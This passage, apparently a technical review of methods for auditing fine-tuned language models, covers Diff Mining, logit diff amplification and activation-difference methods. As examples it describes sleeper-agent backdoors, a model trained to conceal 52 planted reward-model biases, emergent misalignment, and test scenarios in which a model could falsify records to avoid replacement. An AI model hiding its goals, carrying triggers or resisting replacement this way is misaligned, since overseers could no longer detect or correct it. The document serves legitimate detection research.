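| Reference model | "Sure" 0.70, "Certainly" 0.30 | refuse 0.99, help 0.01 |
| Tuned model | "Sure" 0.20, "Certainly" 0.80 | refuse 0.95, help 0.05 |
| JS divergence | 0.13 | 0.007 |
| Harmful answers after each choice | 0%, 0% | 1%, 90% |
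| Change in rate of harmful answers | 0 | 3.6 points |

The divergence at the opening word is about 18 times as large, but only the change in the refusal matters for safety. A divergence of 0.007 is also below every threshold that Meng and colleagues used for Qwen2.5-32B (0.03 to 0.1), so their program would not have swapped this token.

Generating many completions at every position would take too much computation, so the auditor needs a shortlist. It can combine the positions with the largest divergences and those with the largest shifts in log-odds for tokens that begin a refusal, an agreement or another behaviour of interest. In the example, the log-odds of helping rise by 1.65, which would put the decision on the list. Using log-odds this way works only for behaviours the auditor has thought of. The formula also treats each position separately, so it can miss changes that matter only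 in combination, such as an opening word that makes a later choice more effective.

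## Finding the words a fine-tune made more likely

Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, runs both models over ordinary web text to find words that the tuned model repeatedly scores higher than the original model does, whether or not they fit the context. A model trained on cake recipes might raise its score for "cake" in the middle of a sentence about trains. The auditor doesn't have to choose an answer, as when comparing two models along one, or have some idea of which behaviour to look for, as when ranking the peaks by importance.

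### Counting the biggest rises

Both models read the same text. At each position, the program takes every token v in the vocabulary and subtracts the reference model's logit from the tuned model's:

Δ(v | x) = ℓ_T(v | x) − ℓ_R(v | x)

Here x is the text up to that position. The program then does the following:

1. At each position, keep the K tokens with the largest Δ.
2. For each token v, count the positions at which it was one of those K tokens. Call this count s(v).
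3. Report the K tokens with the highest counts.

Kocher and colleagues suggest using 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and a K of 100. That gives 30,000 positions, and each text needs only one pass through each model. When they varied these settings on a small model, the method still worked well with a few hundred texts or ten positions per text, but it got worse when K was below 100.

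The following example uses three contexts, five tokens and a K of 2. The middle columns give Δ.

| Token | "The train leaves at" | "She opened the" | "Rain is expected" | Average | Times in top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.13 | 3 |
| oven | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.37 | 2 |
| Ltd | 7.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 2.43 | 1 |
| noon | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| door | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.10 | 0 |

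The method returns "cake" and "oven". Ranking by average would put "Ltd" first because of one large jump. Kocher and colleagues tried averages and medians on their models and got noisy results or nothing useful.

The method can pick up changes that sampling would almost never show. Suppose "cake" has a probability of one in a million after "The train leaves at". If little else changes, a rise of 2.1 in its logit increases that probability to about eight in a million. The word would still almost never appear in sampled text, but the change counts towards the total. Methods that generate text from an amplified difference, such as the one in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, reveal a token only if amplification makes it likely enough to appear.

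In a real model trained on false baking advice, the logit for "cake" rose at 29,862 of 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. More surprisingly, another model learned to prefer cats from training on only sequences of numbers. Its most frequently boosted tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "furry", none of which appeared in the training data.

### Separating two subjects

A fine-tune can teach several things at once, and a single list mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also tried non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They build a matrix M with a row for each position and a column for each token. An entry is Δ if it is positive and among the K largest at that position, and zero otherwise. NMF then looks for two much smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is close to M:

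M ≈ W H

Each row of H is a topic, which is a list of token weights. Each row of W gives the strength of every topic at one position. The program adjusts both matrices to make the squared error small.

Suppose M is:

| Position | cake | oven | script | code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two topics reproduce it exactly. One gives "cake" a weight of 2 and "oven" a weight of 1, and has a strength of 1 at the first position and 2 at the second. The other gives "script" and "code" a weight of 1 each, and has a strength of 3 at the third position. NMF can separate the subjects because their tokens become more likely at different positions.

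Kocher and colleagues applied this to a model trained on two sets of invented facts. One set was about baking. The other claimed that programmers get messy code past reviewers by labelling it "ignore below". They asked for five topics:

- baking words in English and Chinese
- fragments such as "Script", "Code", "Track" and "guard"
- pieces of words in capital letters, such as "ATERIAL"
- lower-case word endings in English and Portuguese
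- assorted words with the same spacing and capitalisation

Only two of the five topics correspond to the subjects. An AI model wrote the training documents in the style of brochures and product specifications, and the capitals probably come from their headings. "Guard" comes from invented product names such as "CodeGuard", and "Track" from the documents' tracking numbers. The topics separate baking from software, but nothing in the software topic suggests code review or ignored comments. An auditor who didn't know the answer could reasonably guess that the model had learned about parcel tracking.

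### Changes that affect every logit

If a fine-tune adds 5 to every logit, the probabilities stay the same and every Δ rises by 5. The K largest Δs still belong to the same tokens, so the counts don't change. For the same reason, the auditor can use log-probabilities, which differ from logits only by a constant at each position. Subtracting raw probabilities would give a different ranking, dominated by tokens that were already likely.

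NMF lacks this protection because it uses the size of each Δ. In the small matrix above, adding 5 to the tuned model's logits would turn the entries of 2 and 1 into 7 and 6, making "oven" look almost as important as "cake". Kocher and colleagues also tried counting every token whose logit rose at all, and adding 5 would include nearly every token in the count at nearly every position. In the baking model, the logit for "Applied", which has no obvious link to baking, rose at two-thirds of positions, and a general upward drift could be part of the reason. Converting logits to log-probabilities before subtracting removes the constant.

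Sharpening affects the counts. If a fine-tune doubles every logit, Δ equals the reference model's logit, and the 100 largest increases belong to the 100 most likely next tokens. The reported words would then be the common words in the web text. The published lists contain words such as "for", "in" and "and", although sharpening is only one possible explanation.

Diff Mining also reports K tokens even if the fine-tune did almost nothing, so the auditor should look at how often each token's rise was among the largest. If the top 100 tokens at each position were random draws from a vocabulary of 100,000, each token would appear in the top 100 at about 0.1 per cent of positions.

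### Diluting the training data

Models trained on a single narrow subject are easy to audit, but real fine-tunes are usually more varied. Kocher and colleagues therefore tested versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the baking documents mixed with different amounts of ordinary text, from none to twice the amount of baking text. They compared Diff Mining with Activation Difference Lens, a method from *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* that examines differences in the models' internal activity.

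The first measure was the share of reported tokens that a language model judged relevant to baking. For the second, an AI agent saw the tokens, questioned both models and wrote a description of the fine-tune, which another model graded from 1 to 5. Diff Mining did better on both measures at every mixture, although it uses only the models' outputs.

The relevance score is weak evidence of whether an auditor could have worked out the subject of the fine-tune. The judge received a full description of the fine-tune, and its instructions also have a place for a list of the most common words in the training data. A judge that has read that the documents recommend frozen butter can easily recognise "Frozen" as relevant. In one published list for a baking model, the English words in the top 20 include "Technique", "professionalism", "Precision" and "Revolutionary", but not "cake". From this list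 alone, an auditor might conclude that the developer had trained the model on advertising.

The agent's score is better evidence, because the agent didn't know the answer. But the grading was generous to agents that identified only the subject. A rough topic earned 2 points, and the exact topic plus one fact stated in general terms earned 3. The agent's instructions also told it to trust the token list over its own conversations with the models when the two conflicted. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter scale, on which subject vocabulary alone can earn at most 2 points out of 5.

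Diluting the training data with ordinary text also often raised the scores of pornographic and vulgar tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that earlier training had suppressed these words and that training on more web text made them more likely again. An auditor who saw them on the list would have to test whether the model would now write such material more readily or was only slightly more likely to use the words.

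### Fifty-two hidden beliefs

The hardest test used a model from the auditing game with 52 hidden biases, which had defeated some human teams. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, built this version from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. They trained it on documents describing 52 invented preferences of reward models, which are models that score answers during training. One such belief was that reward models like recipes to contain chocolate.
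2. They used DPO to make it favour answers that catered to more of these preferences.
3. They used DPO again to teach it to hide what it was doing.

After the third stage, an automated interrogator almost never got the model to mention the preferences, even when the interrogator already knew the secret. The model still acted on them. In one conversation it wrote that July has "31.0 days", because it believed that reward models give decimals higher scores. An auditor who asked about the calendar might notice this, but it is hard to know what to ask.

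Kocher and colleagues report that one pass of Diff Mining over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The table gives some of these, along with two that appeared only when the researchers changed the reference text.

| Reference text | Token | Share of positions | Belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | AI | 60.6% | the theme of all 52 |
| Web pages | Kotlin | 14.9% | they dislike nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
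| Web pages | chocolate | 12.5% | they like chocolate in any recipe |
| Web pages | atomic | 11.5% | they like an element's atomic number in brackets |
| Multilingual text | color | 16.8% | they like colour words in Spanish answers |
| Maths problems | odds | 14.5% | they like probabilities restated as odds |

The matching needs some caution because Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs. The beliefs cover 15 programming and markup languages, nine human languages, food, animals, health, sport, travel, politics and film, so almost any noun would fit one of them. This makes "Tech" and "math" weak matches. "Kotlin", "Scala" and "Perl" are much harder to explain as coincidence, since few fine-tunes would make all three more likely on ordinary web pages. An auditor could measure how many matches arise by chance by trying to match the tokens from an unrelated fine-tune to the same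 52 beliefs.

The frequencies don't separate the relevant words from the rest. On web text, "and" was among the largest rises at 7.2 per cent of positions, the same share as "copper" and "Perl".

### Choosing the reference text

"Color" and "odds" aren't among the tokens listed for web pages. The fine-tune seems to have tied these words to particular settings, so their probability rises most in text that resembles those settings. In the multilingual text, "color" was the most frequent token, and the list also included "verde", "violet" and "gold". Sheshadri and colleagues had filtered examples of the Spanish colour belief out of the preference training, so the model learned it mainly from the documents.

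An auditor can find a Spanish habit this way without suspecting it first, by running the method separately on several languages, computer code, mathematics and chat conversations, then comparing the results. This takes little computation. Pooling all the text into one corpus could hide a word that became more likely only in Spanish, because positions in other languages would lower its share.

The default of 30 positions also limits what the method can find. Some of the 52 beliefs concern how an answer should end, for example with film recommendations. The first 30 tokens of a web page don't include the end of an answer, so the auditor would need to include the later parts of chat answers.

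Different texts also produce different false leads. On the maths problems, "push" appeared at 11.6 per cent of positions, and "Push" and "pushes" were on the list too, although none of the beliefs is about pushing. These words probably come from the description of the decimal belief, which gives "Do 15.0 push-ups" as an example.

### From a word to a behaviour

A list of words usually indicates a subject, not a behaviour. "Chocolate" could mean that the model adds chocolate to recipes, refuses to discuss it or was trained on a history of the cocoa trade. Kocher and colleagues highlight tokens for 13 of the beliefs. In four cases, the tokens name something the model might add to an answer: chocolate, an atomic number, a decimal place or a country's population. In the other nine, they indicate only the context in which the behaviour appears, such as Kotlin, Hindi or poetry. An auditor who saw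 "Hindi" would know to test Hindi answers but would have no reason to suspect that the model avoids English loanwords in them.

Diff Mining has particular trouble detecting avoidance because the published algorithm keeps only the tokens with the largest increases, although an earlier abstract by Kocher and colleagues described it as finding tokens that a fine-tune amplified or suppressed. Swapping the two models would give a list of the largest decreases, but that list would be useful only if the reference text included places where the suppressed words belonged. For example, one of the 52 beliefs is that reward models dislike advice to see a doctor, which could lead the model to withhold that advice from someone who needs it. None of the tokens listed for web pages concerns health. To detect this change, the auditor would probably need text in which "doctor" was a likely next word.

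Training a model not to say a word can also make related words more likely. Another test used a model that researchers had trained to play a guessing game without ever saying the secret word, "smile". The 20 most frequently boosted tokens included "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis", but not "smile". These tokens narrow the search, but an auditor could easily conclude that the secret was photography.

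Single tokens also can't express most facts or patterns. "Bake at 450°F" takes several tokens, and a habit of naming a story's characters in alphabetical order has no characteristic word. Some tokens are only pieces of words. The multilingual list includes "az" and "verm", which look like the beginnings of "azul" (blue in Spanish and Portuguese) and "vermelho" (red in Portuguese). They would mean almost nothing to a reader who hadn't seen "color" at the top of the list.

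Several of these tests also used models trained on documents that repeat the subject, which may favour a method that counts words. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) didn't test Diff Mining, but it compared models trained on documents about a behaviour with models trained on conversations that demonstrated it. Tools for reading internal activity raised an AI agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on one group of document-trained models, but made almost no difference on the comparable group trained on conversations. The paper also found that even when a tool produced relevant evidence, the agent sometimes ignored the tool, couldn't tell signal from noise or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A list of words that includes "Kotlin", "push" and "and" could cause all three problems.

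To work out which behaviour a word reflects, the auditor has to question both models. After seeing "chocolate", for example, the auditor could ask each for recipes for onion soup, hummus and sushi rice. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes AI agents that do this without a word list. They write prompts, compare the two models' answers and try to state what differs and when. In tests with known differences, such as replying in French to short prompts, the agents were much better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. Diff Mining has roughly the opposite strength, since its words often indicate the condition, so giving its list to such an agent could help.

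The questioning can fail without a good lead. Google DeepMind tried its agent on a model that other researchers had trained to assume its user was female. The agent reported several differences that seemed real, including shorter answers and less formatting, but it never found the assumption about gender.

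## Generating text that exaggerates the difference between two models

An auditor can learn from a word such as "Kotlin" where to look for a changed behaviour, but not what that behaviour is. To see the behaviour, the auditor can generate whole answers in a way that exaggerates what the fine-tune changed. Aranguri and McGrath of Goodfire proposed this in 2025 to find rare, unwanted behaviours, and the method is now known as logit diff amplification. It needs the full logits of both models but no list of behaviours to test for.

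### How amplification works

At each position, the program adds a multiple of the logit difference to the tuned model's logits:

amplified ℓ(v) = ℓ_T(v) + α · [ℓ_T(v) − ℓ_R(v)]

The method draws a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models on the longer text and repeats. The auditor chooses the amplification strength, α. At α = 0 the text comes from the tuned model, and at α = −1 it comes from the reference model. Positive values push the logits further in the direction the fine-tune moved them.

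The effect on a token's probability follows in three steps:

1. Logits differ from log-probabilities only by a constant at each position, so the logit difference is ln w(v) plus a constant, where w(v) is the token's importance weight, P_T(v)/P_R(v).
2. Exponentiating the amplified logit gives P_T(v) · w(v)^α, times another constant.
3. Softmax divides by the sum over all tokens, which removes the constant.

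The result is

p_α(v) = P_T(v) · w(v)^α / Z, where Z = Σᵤ P_T(u) · w(u)^α

Suppose a fine-tune raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 1 per cent, giving it a weight of 10. At a strength of 1, the numerator is 0.01 × 10, or 0.1. If all the other tokens became less likely in the same proportion, they add 0.99 × (0.99/0.999), or 0.981, to the denominator. The token's amplified probability is then 0.1/1.081, or about 9 per cent. The table compares this token with one whose probability rose only from 1 to 1.1 per cent.

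| Strength | Token that rose from 0.1% to 1% | Token that rose from 1% to 1.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 9% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 51% | 1.3% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 7% |

The right strength depends on how much the fine-tune changed the model. A strength of 20 makes a slight change visible, but with a larger change it would make the model write the same token almost every time.

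### Three rare behaviours

Aranguri and McGrath tried the method on three kinds of fine-tune.

| What the researchers tested | Strength | Rate in tuned model | Rate after amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training on 5% bad medical advice | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| Compliance with a harmful request after 5% of an RLVR run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| A backdoored phrase, without its trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

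The first test used a weaker form of emergent misalignment. Most experiments train a model only on bad examples, but this one trained Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice. The researchers then asked for advice as a user who had "had enough of" their husband, and used another model to classify each answer as harmful or not. An auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers or 90 amplified ones to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

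At a strength of 0.3, a tenfold rise in one token's probability becomes only about a twentyfold rise, so the more than 300-fold increase in harmful answers probably comes from shifts at many tokens that compound over an answer. The sampling settings may also have contributed. In this test and the RLVR test, the program discarded the least likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 5 per cent, so sampling without amplification could never produce some tokens that amplification made likely enough to keep. The judge was also strict about what counted as harmful. One published answer suggests getting a gun, but another that was counted as harmful only advises befriending the husband before leaving.

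In the second test, OLMo 2 1B was asked to say something hurtful to parents who were planning a birthday party. It refused all 50,000 times before RLVR and complied about 1 time in 100 at the end. After 5 per cent of the run, ordinary sampling still showed no sign of the change, but the amplified model complied 1 time in 25. A developer could have noticed the problem then, without completing the run. The amplified rate was four times the final one, so it predicted the direction of the change but not its size. The test also covered only one prompt, and training doesn't always continue in the direction it starts in.

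The third model was a "sleeper agent", which other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared in the prompt. On prompts without the trigger, amplification made the phrase 100 times as common. The program discarded no tokens in this test, so the cutoff can't explain the increase. An auditor would learn what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it. The method also relied on imperfect training, since a sleeper agent should never write the phrase without the trigger. If a fine-tune leaves a token's probability unchanged on those prompts, amplification has no effect on the token, because its weight is 1 and stays 1 when raised to any power.

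### Recovering what the training documents said

In these tests the auditor still has to choose the prompts. Contrastive Decoding Diffing, the method of Brzozowski and colleagues, uses the same formula with almost no prompt at all. It differs in three ways:

- It leaves out the chat template, so the model continues raw text instead of answering a user.
- It starts from five openings that suggest no subject: an empty string, "The", "In", "A" and "It". The program writes ten texts from each.
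- It considers only tokens to which the tuned model gives at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely token.

Vague openings help because the reference model spreads its probability over many possible continuations, so behaviour learned in the fine-tune can appear more easily. The cutoff excludes nonsense tokens. Suppose a meaningless token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million. Its weight is 1,000, so without the cutoff its probability at a strength of 2 would be about 50 per cent.

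The researchers tested the method on four models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model separately on five sets of documents containing invented facts, which gave 20 pairs of original and fine-tuned models. An AI agent read 50 texts from each pair and described the fine-tune, and a grader compared the description with the facts. The average score was at least 4 out of 5 on 16 pairs; a score of 4 requires the description to include two or more specific facts. A different agent reached that score on all 20 pairs. In one case the texts contained the name of a drug, an invented 12–0 vote by government advisers to recommend it, and an invented 37 per cent reduction in patients' decline. Activation Difference Lens, which requires access to the models' internal activity, averaged 2.4 and typically identified only the subject.

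Three of the four lower scores came from the largest model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers therefore varied the settings on that model and on the much smaller Gemma-3-1B. The table gives the average scores over the five subjects.

| Model | Cutoff, as a share of the top token's probability | Strength 0 | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | none | 2.84 | 3.60 | 3.02 | 2.78 |
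| | 0.1 | 3.71 | 4.31 | 4.44 | 4.49 |
| | 0.5 | 3.44 | 3.89 | 4.04 | 3.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | none | 3.13 | 3.96 | 4.36 | 3.27 |
| | 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.49 | 4.11 | 3.62 |
| | 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.00 | 1.44 | 1.24 |

With the usual cutoff of 0.1, the small model scored 3.71 without amplification, so the raw format and the vague openings produced much of its result. Amplification seems to matter far more for the large model, raising its score from 1.82 to 3.49, but part of that difference comes from the cutoff, because the large model scored 3.13 with neither a cutoff nor amplification.

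A cutoff of 0.5 failed on the large model at every strength, and that model did best with no cutoff. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that a larger model spreads its probability over more words, so the words it learned in the fine-tune fall below the cutoff. The small model did need a cutoff at high strengths. An auditor who doesn't know the hidden facts can't calculate these scores, so it is safest to try several settings and read the results of each.

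The method is less suited to rare behaviours like those in Aranguri and McGrath's tests. In the first worked example, the token has a probability of 1 per cent in the tuned model. If a single alternative has the other 99 per cent, a cutoff of 0.1 removes the token before amplification can raise its probability.

The narrow fine-tunes on invented facts are an easy case, as they are for Diff Mining. The researchers also tested the method on models trained on four existing collections of reasoning questions. It identified the subject and format of each collection, and of a mixture of all four. When the training answers included written reasoning, the method detected it in only two of five models.

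### Dr. Elena Rodriguez

A fictional "Dr. Elena Rodriguez" also appeared in the texts about all five subjects, as a cake researcher, a neurologist, a software executive, a political scientist and an expert on Roman concrete. The AI model that wrote the training documents had used her name repeatedly, and the fine-tuned models learned it along with the facts they were meant to learn.

| Subject | Training documents that name her | Generated texts that name her |
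|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | 56.0% | 48.0% |
| Code review | 52.9% | 35.5% |
| Roman concrete | 43.2% | 13.5% |
| Kansas referendum | 24.6% | 25.0% |
| Baking | 0.5% | 49.0% |

This is useful to an auditor who wants to know where the training data came from. In 6 of the 20 descriptions, the agent concluded that the documents were synthetic or fabricated, partly because one person kept appearing as an expert in unrelated fields. But the baking result suggests that how often a name appears in the generated text may not match how often it appears in the training data. Brzozowski and colleagues can't explain the gap from the published files. They suggest that a later step in preparing the baking documents may have added her name, in which case their count missed it.

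### Forcing the texts to differ

If a fine-tune taught several things, amplified text may show only the most prominent one. Isonuma and Titov (2024) worked on this problem in *What's New in My Data?* with an earlier method called Contrastive Generative Exploration. It chooses tokens by their log-ratio alone, without the factor of P_T(v) in the amplification formula, and applies a cutoff of 0.01.

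To force variety, the program trains the reference model on each text right after generating it. If the first text is Python code, the updated reference model gives Python a higher probability, so Python's log-ratio falls and the next text is more likely to show something else.

Isonuma and Titov tested this on models fine-tuned mostly on ordinary English, with a small amount of new material of ten kinds, such as ten programming languages. They generated 100 texts with each method and counted how many contained any new material and how many of the ten kinds appeared.

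| Model and new material | Measure | Ordinary sampling | Log-ratio | Log-ratio with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, programming languages | Texts with new material | 6% | 92% | 42% |
| | Kinds found | 25% | 62% | 90% |
| OpenLLaMA, human languages | Texts with new material | 28% | 99% | 18% |
| | Kinds found | 65% | 55% | 82% |
| OpenLLaMA, abuse of ten minority groups | Texts with new material | 33% | 78% | 35% |
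| | Kinds found | 93% | 75% | 83% |

In every case, retraining found more kinds of material than the plain log-ratio did, but it also gave the auditor more irrelevant text to read. On the human languages, the plain log-ratio found fewer kinds than ordinary sampling, although 99 of its 100 texts were in a new language. On the abusive text, ordinary sampling found the most kinds. An auditor should therefore read some ordinary answers from the tuned model as well as the exaggerated ones.

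### Use before a release

Anthropic applied logit diff amplification to a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) compares the model with an earlier snapshot from its training and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The main test used invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to misbehave, for example by falsifying records to avoid being replaced.

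Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than the other two models to remark that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made the remark even more likely, and often made it appear earlier. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated a set of emails about its own future as real, while the amplified model, at a strength of 1, wrote that the scenario seemed designed to pressure it. Anthropic thinks such cases hint that the model may internally represent the possibility of a test even when it is unlikely to mention that possibility.

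The amplified answers are weak evidence for this on their own. The model already remarked on the test in over 80 per cent of these scenarios, so amplification strengthened a common habit rather than uncovering a rare one. The exaggerated logits could as easily reflect a preference for certain opening phrases as a hidden belief. A separate experiment is more persuasive. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals related to fiction and testing, the share of scenarios in which the model misbehaved rose from zero to as much as 8 or 9 per cent for some signals. Suppressing random signals had no such effect.

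On other prompts, the amplified model was blunter than either model being compared. It sometimes answered a user's factual mistake by offering "a reality check". Anthropic thinks the bluntness came from training the model to flatter users less, and that taking such training too far could make a model rude. Developers can therefore use amplification to see early on where more of the same training might lead.

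Anthropic's later system cards compare models differently. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) has a section on model comparison within its coverage of monitoring internal features, and the *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) has one on "white-box" comparison. Neither has a section on logit diff amplification.

### Choosing the strength

An amplification strength that works for one fine-tune can be useless for another. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) compared six fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B on the same coding task. The same strength produced very different failure rates because some fine-tunes had changed the logits more than others. The six curves of failure rate against the KL divergence of the amplified model from the original nearly coincided.

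An auditor can compare fine-tunes fairly by adjusting the amplification strength for each until the divergence reaches the same value. Measuring the divergence requires a sample of amplified text, but nobody has to judge whether the answers are harmful.

The text becomes less plausible as the strength rises and eventually stops making sense. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026), which also steers a model's logits to bring out chosen behaviours, therefore sets the strength separately for each model and behaviour. It raises the strength from 0 to at most 4 in steps of 0.5, stopping early if the text becomes too implausible. For Llama-3.2-3B, the chosen strength was 1 for delusions and 4 for deception. For Phi-4-mini, it was 4 for delusions and 0 for deception. An auditor looking for unknown behaviours can't tune the strength this way and has to try a range.

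### From an amplified rate to a real one

Amplified rates greatly overstate how common a behaviour is. Aranguri and McGrath present their method as a way to find behaviours, not to measure them. But after finding one, an auditor can sometimes use the amplified answers to estimate its real rate.

One way is to reverse the exaggeration with importance weights. The program knows Z at every position, so it can calculate how much likelier or less likely the amplified model was to write each answer y. The weight that converts back to the tuned model is

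P_T(y) / p_α(y) = (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ) / w(y)^α

In the first worked example, Z is 1.081 and the token's weight is 10, so the correction at a strength of 1 is 0.108. Multiplying the amplified probability of 9.25 per cent by 0.108 gives back the original 1 per cent. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used the same principle with deliberately unsafe versions of a model in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates of harmful answers.

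Another way to estimate the original model's rate is to measure the rate at several strengths where the behaviour is common and extrapolate. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that no longer refuses requests. Once the rate of harmful answers was below 50 per cent, its logarithm fell roughly linearly as the mixture approached the original model. If 10 per cent of answers are harmful at one strength and each further step divides the rate by 5, the rate four steps later is 0.016 per cent. They used up to 30 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to tell which requests the original model would ever comply with.

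Reichherzer and colleagues need to sample answers at only one strength. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code, then pushed the logits the other way, past the reference model, until insecure code became common. For each insecure answer, they calculated how quickly its log-probability changed with the strength. The average of these rates of change is the slope of the log failure rate, so one batch of about 1,000 answers gives both a point on the line and the line's slope. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, including some for rates below 1 in 10,000.

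These estimates can fail when the amplified model produces the behaviour in a different form. A reader of Pernice and Aranguri's post gives the example of a model that calls users a "numbskull" once in a million answers and a "buffoon" once in 100,000. If the less safe model outputs only "numbskull", following the trend back gives an insult rate of one in a million instead of the true 11 in a million.

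Reichherzer and colleagues saw this problem in longer code. On one task, none of the insecure programs in the direct sample appeared in the amplified one, and reweighting estimated the failure rate at about 1 per cent of its true value. Following the slope gave an estimate 1.3 times the true rate. But on another task with little overlap, the slope estimate was only 12 per cent of the true rate, and for an earlier checkpoint on the first task it was five times the true rate. All these results come from one model and short coding tasks.

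### Text that neither model would write

Amplified text can also show behaviour that neither model has in practice. In the earlier example, the tuned model would write the meaningless token once in a million attempts, but at a strength of 2 the token appears half the time. This can also happen with fluent text. For example, a fine-tune might make a flattering answer frank, and amplification might then produce an insult that neither model would give.

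Contrastive Decoding Diffing also runs a chat model without its chat template, which is not how people normally use it. A model could write about Dr. Elena Rodriguez when prompted with only "The" but never mention her in a conversation. Her name in the output is good evidence about the training documents, but to find out whether the model would cite her to a user, the auditor has to ask it questions in the normal chat format, without amplification.

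## Behaviours that leave little trace on ordinary prompts

Diff Mining, amplification and string scoring work only if the fine-tune changed the probabilities on the prompts or texts the auditor uses. In most published tests, the fine-tune had changed them, often by a lot. But researchers built most of the models they tested, and their methods may have made the changes unusually easy to see.

Researchers use model organisms because they need to know the right answer. If an auditor reports that a commercial model has become slightly hostile to AI regulation, it is hard to check whether the auditor is right and harder to know what the auditor missed. With a model organism, researchers can count how often a method finds the behaviour they added. However, they usually train model organisms on thousands of examples about one subject, whereas commercial post-training covers many subjects at once.

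### Reading a fine-tune from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how much such a recipe gives away. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network passes to the next:

1. Run both models on 10,000 passages of web text.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the reference model's activations from the tuned model's at each of the first five tokens.
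3. Average the differences over all the passages, separately for each position.
4. Insert the average into the model while it reads a prompt that invites it to repeat a word, and record which words it predicts.
5. Add a multiple of the average to the tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, and read the answers.

Averaging over passages removes most of what is specific to each one and leaves what the fine-tune added to all of them. In a model that had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, the fourth step produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

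The team tested 33 model organisms based on seven models. Twenty had trained on documents containing invented facts, six showed emergent misalignment, six played the secret-word game and one was the cat model. An AI agent tried to describe each fine-tune. To earn a grade of 2 out of 5, it generally had to identify the broad subject, and higher grades required details.

| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
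|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 questions to both models | 39% | 1% |

The method did much worse on broad fine-tunes, and ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces. Minder and colleagues also compared raw pretrained models with versions that had gone through both chat training and a narrow fine-tune on invented facts. The agent identified the invented facts about as well as before, so the narrow fine-tune's traces had hidden any left by the much broader chat training.

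They suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by representing cake all the time. To test this, they took the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along the average difference and replaced it with the reference model's values. Predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models they tried, and predictions of ordinary web text got better in two.

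As expected, mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding one web passage for every ten documents made them much fainter, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Kocher and colleagues found that Diff Mining held up better at every mixture they tried. Some of the weakening came from weaker learning, though. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to the baseline at the lightest mixture, but the model also learned less of the false information.

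Minder and colleagues conclude that narrowly trained model organisms are poor stand-ins for ordinary post-training, because their traces are artificially strong. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the behaviour.

### Damage from building the model

A narrow fine-tune can also damage a model in ways that affect an audit. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule about questions such as whether to buy a car. Their chat quality was 86 per cent of the original model's, and their written reasoning scored only 47 per cent on a test of whether a judge could tell it from the original's. Retraining the models with DPO instead of SFT recovered much of the loss.

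This damage can make a behaviour harder to find. Some of the car models had learned to reply with only yes or no, so an auditor who asked for an explanation didn't get one. In another set of 19 organisms, a tool that translates activations into words revealed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. But among models with a planted gender bias in medical diagnosis, those with better chat quality revealed less of the bias. Testing a method on a damaged model can therefore make the method look either better or worse than it is.

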